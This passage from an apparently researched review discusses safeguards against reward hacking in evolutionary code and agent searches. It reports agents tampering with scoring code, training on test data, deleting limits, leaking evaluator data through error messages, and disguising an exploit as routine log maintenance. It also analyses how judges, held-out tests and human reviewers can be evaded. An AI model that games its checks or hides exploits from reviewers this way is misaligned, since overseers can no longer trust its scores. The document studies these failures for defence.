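*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar routine. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They would start with a small run, check the winning probe on held-out measures, work out why those results lagged behind the optimised score, and then start a larger run. They also encountered reward hacking.

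### The safety case for DGM

Zhang and colleagues write that DGM's modifications are "autonomously evaluated without any human intervention". They monitored scores and code changes, but an agent could become a parent without anyone approving its changes.

The researchers argue that their precautions were enough for this experiment. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit and restricted network access, and could not alter the host computer. An agent could edit only its own Python code, and the search rewarded only performance on coding benchmarks. The archive recorded each modification, so a person could later trace a lineage and undo a change. The researchers did not use the evolved agents for real software development, and they found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

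They do not extend this argument to more capable systems. They attribute the experiment's safety partly to the limits of the language models of the time and say that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. They also warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-editing could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

The precautions fit a short experiment whose products nobody deploys. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do during the run but does not show what the agent will do outside it. An archive helps only if someone reads it, as the researchers did when they found that agent 114 had removed the markers. DGM ran on a 2024 model, so anyone who repeats the search with a current model has to make the safety case again.

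### Evaluators that variants cannot edit

Unlike ordinary software checks, a safeguard that decides which variants survive a search can select for variants that evade it. Ofria's filter deleted programs that copied themselves quickly in a test environment, and the survivors were programs that copied slowly there but quickly elsewhere. It therefore matters which exploits each safeguard would miss.

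The most basic safeguard is to prevent agents from changing the scoring code. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this on three tasks in which an agent trains a machine-learning model and receives a test score. The agent could cheat by changing how the score was calculated or by training on the test data. Agents not told to cheat tried to tamper with the scoring code in about half of the episodes. Locking the code eliminated this but increased the median running time by 25–31%. With the same overhead, a two-week DGM run would take about 18 days.

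The lock did not prevent training on the test data. When Atinafu and Cohen used scripted attacks, each defence blocked only one kind of cheating, and only the two together blocked both.

*Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves scaffolds, backs up the evaluator, the tasks and the tests before every edit and restores them afterwards. Variants run without a network connection, and the held-out tasks are not in their environment. A variant can still write the search tasks into its own scaffold, which raises its score without touching a protected file.

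A locked evaluator can also leak information. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 search runs in which the system sent error messages back to the language model. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed where the evaluator was stored. No program used this information or reconstructed the hidden test cases. In two runs on a bin-packing problem, however, programs deliberately triggered errors to send data back to the model. In one of them, the model first tested whether its error message would come back. Its next program simulated about 150 packing rules on data it had generated itself and put their rankings in the error message. This let the search test many rules in a single evaluation, though it did not inflate a score. The researchers later restricted the feedback.

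Restricting feedback doesn't have to hurt the search. On one of Cheng and colleagues' scheduling problems, showing the model only the five worst scenarios reduced cost by 13.0%, compared with 10.2% when it was shown a full breakdown and 7.7% when it was shown only the total cost. Cheng and colleagues think too much detail leads to overfitting.

A lock therefore removes the most direct exploits, and selection can then favour indirect ones, such as agent 114's change to the log.

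### Held-out tests

*Harmony Harness* required its scaffolds to produce secure results. Held-out tests showed that every method it compared lost part of its apparent security gain on tasks of a different kind, and the strongest baseline that folded security into a single score lost all of its gain. The paper's own method had a security score of 93.3 on the search tasks, but the paper gives that figure no weight and relies on held-out scores of 86.7 on similar tasks and 66.7 on different ones.

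*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well held-out tests detect gaming. It gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests, and held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that did not work in general, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a special case.

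The held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Claude Code wrote three programs that passed every visible and held-out test by using shortcuts that did not solve the problem.

Selection cannot act directly on a test that the search never uses. *Evo-Bench* (2026) runs its held-out test only after the winning scaffold is final, and returns nothing to the search. But people can still select on the test by using its scores to choose between runs. If a team runs 20 searches that produce equally good agents, tests each winner on 50 held-out tasks, and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be about 13 points too high on average, given a standard error of 7 points.

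Repeatedly checking held-out results, changing the set-up and rerunning the search has the same weakness, because the team keeps the changes that raise the held-out score. To get an unbiased final score, the team needs another set of cases that nobody has looked at. Setting those cases aside leaves fewer for the search, which makes its scores noisier.

### Small edits instead of full rewrites

Cheng and colleagues found that reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make small edits. In a problem about placing language models on graphics chips, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the chips' memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and ran without a limit. In a problem about copying data between cloud regions, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses a path.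 A full rewrite left out part of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90%.

One recommendation is to start with small edits and allow full rewrites later if the search needs more variety. It comes with examples of exploits but no rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The memory limit is protected when it sits outside the part of the file that the model may edit. The size of an edit matters less, as the five-character deletion in Poudel and colleagues' cache experiments showed. A search that relies on this safeguard has to reject edits outside that part automatically.

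Small edits also make review easier, because a person can read a 20-line change much faster than a 400-line program. But the search may explore less and retune more numbers, as DeepSeek's model did in EvoTrace when it wrote patches.

A limit on the size of each edit does not limit how much a program can change over many generations. Cheng and colleagues compare the limit to penalties in reinforcement learning that keep a model close to its previous version, but ten edits of 20 lines can replace an entire 200-line program. An exploit that needs several harmless-looking edits can still evolve if the intermediate versions score well enough to survive.

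### A second agent that bars exploits from breeding

In Vesper, a second agent reads each new program after the evaluator has scored it. If this agent judges that the program exploits the evaluator, the program cannot become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii have the largest possible sum. Every search had the same budget of 40 million tokens, and the detector always used the cheaper of two models. These are the results, averaged over two runs except for the best scores:

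| Model writing the programs | Detector | Programs | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | on | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | off | 452 | not measured | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | on | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | off | 110 | not measured | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model and no detector, some programs scored more than ten billion, so Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before they reported the best one. They write that the detector, a second agent, improved the stronger model's results, but their table shows that it only tied with this filter for impossible scores, which takes one line of code. The detector also used part of the budget, so the search produced a quarter fewer programs.

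A program can fully check whether circles overlap or leave the square, so fixing the evaluator would have been the better remedy. A second agent would be more useful on tasks that have no complete check, but its own mistakes are also harder to discover there.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they tested only two models on one task. The stronger model's exploit rate was 16.6% when agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, so the rate can double without changing the model.

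The number of exploits the detector missed is not reported, and it matters a lot in an evolutionary search. Suppose a run produces 27 exploits and the detector catches each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is about 75%. If the detector catches 99%, the chance is still 24%. A single missed exploit may be enough to spread, because its copies inherit whatever hid it from the detector. False alarms also hurt the search by removing legitimate programs that might have led to something better.

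### Language-model judges

EvilGenie reports the error counts that Vesper lacks. Gabor and colleagues gave several language models the problem statement and the submitted program, and asked whether the program was a reward hack, a shortcut or a legitimate attempt. They compared the answers with human judgements on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules.

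| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Missed hacks, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Missed hacks, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues call the judges highly effective on clear problems, but only four of the 12 hacks they count were on those problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four about 6% of the time. The total is also uncertain, because the figures for each judge add up to 11. The human reviewers did not read every submission that the judges passed, so a hack that fooled all the judges might not appear in the table.

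Gabor and colleagues warn that contest programs are probably much easier to judge than larger codebases with more complex goals. They cite a study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects. They also compare their figures with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's more complex tasks, the miss rate was the same, about one in six, but the false-alarm rate was 4.6% instead of 1%.

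Even with these errors, a judge could make human review feasible. If nearly all of EvoTrace's programs were legitimate, a false-alarm rate between 1% and 4.6% would wrongly flag about 110 to 490 of them. A person could read those in 9 to 41 hours, plus time for the real exploits, instead of spending 889 hours on every program.

These error rates come from single attempts, so none of the programs had survived earlier rounds of judging. A search that uses the judge as a filter would favour programs that the judge tends to approve. The judge also reads the comments in the code, so a comment that makes an exploit sound routine could help the exploit survive. Agent 114's comment about using a "structured format" might have had this effect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, mentions language models that manipulated a labelling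 system to make their performance look better.

A team can reduce this pressure by using the judge only as an alarm, sending its verdicts to a person and not using them to choose which variants become parents. The search then doesn't automatically favour variants that evade the judge. But an exploit can take over the population before the person responds. And if the team keeps changing the set-up until the judge raises no alarms, the team itself is selecting for set-ups that evade the judge.

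### When a person should look

Some researchers hold that people need to check only the final result. The argument comes from mathematics, where results can be checked exactly, and Cheng and colleagues extend much of it to computer systems. A program can easily check whether a scheduler has assigned every task or a router has forwarded every packet. The evolved code in their case studies was also short enough for them to understand. On this view, reading earlier generations is mostly wasted effort, because few programs in EvoTrace were ancestors of a winner.

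One result shows that the final check needs a person as well as an evaluator. The task was to share work among the parts of a language model known as experts, and one program balanced the load by giving 97% of the experts no weight. The evaluator accepted this until the researchers added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

The opposing view is that no final check on an agent can be as complete as the check on a packing of circles. An agent's behaviour depends on the task, the tools and the language model, and a benchmark tests only a small part of that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' warning about amplified misalignment supports this view, although they ran DGM without requiring its changes to be approved first. Agents also act during the search, and in a system like DGM they write their successors, so harm can occur before there is a final result to check.

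Reviewing each change early is easier than reviewing an agent that contains dozens of them, and it lets a person stop a bad change before other variants inherit it. Early review does not make up for an incomplete test, however, because reading an agent's code won't reveal everything the model will do with it.

For mathematical constructions with a complete check, reviewing only the result is better, provided the programs run in a sandbox. A team might still look earlier to save money, as AlphaEvolve's users do when they stop a run that is exploiting a loophole. Schedulers and other system code fall in between. The final program is usually short enough to read, but it also needs tests on new workloads. Reading a random sample during the run adds little work. If 8% of the variants were exploits, a random sample of 50 programs would include at least one exploit about 98% of the time and take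 roughly four hours to read.

The case for reviewing variants before they become parents is strongest for agents that edit their own code, and review also costs the least there relative to the cost of the run. Reading DGM's 80 agents for an hour each would cost $8,000 at $100 an hour, compared with about $22,000 for the run. A search that accepts few changes would need even less review. Srikanth and colleagues' AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, so one person could have read all seven in a day.

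However, selection can favor changes that get past a human reviewer, just as it can favor changes that get past an automated check. A reviewer who has approved 60 tidy changes in a row may read the next one less carefully. The changes most likely to get through would then be those that look like routine maintenance, as agent 114's did.
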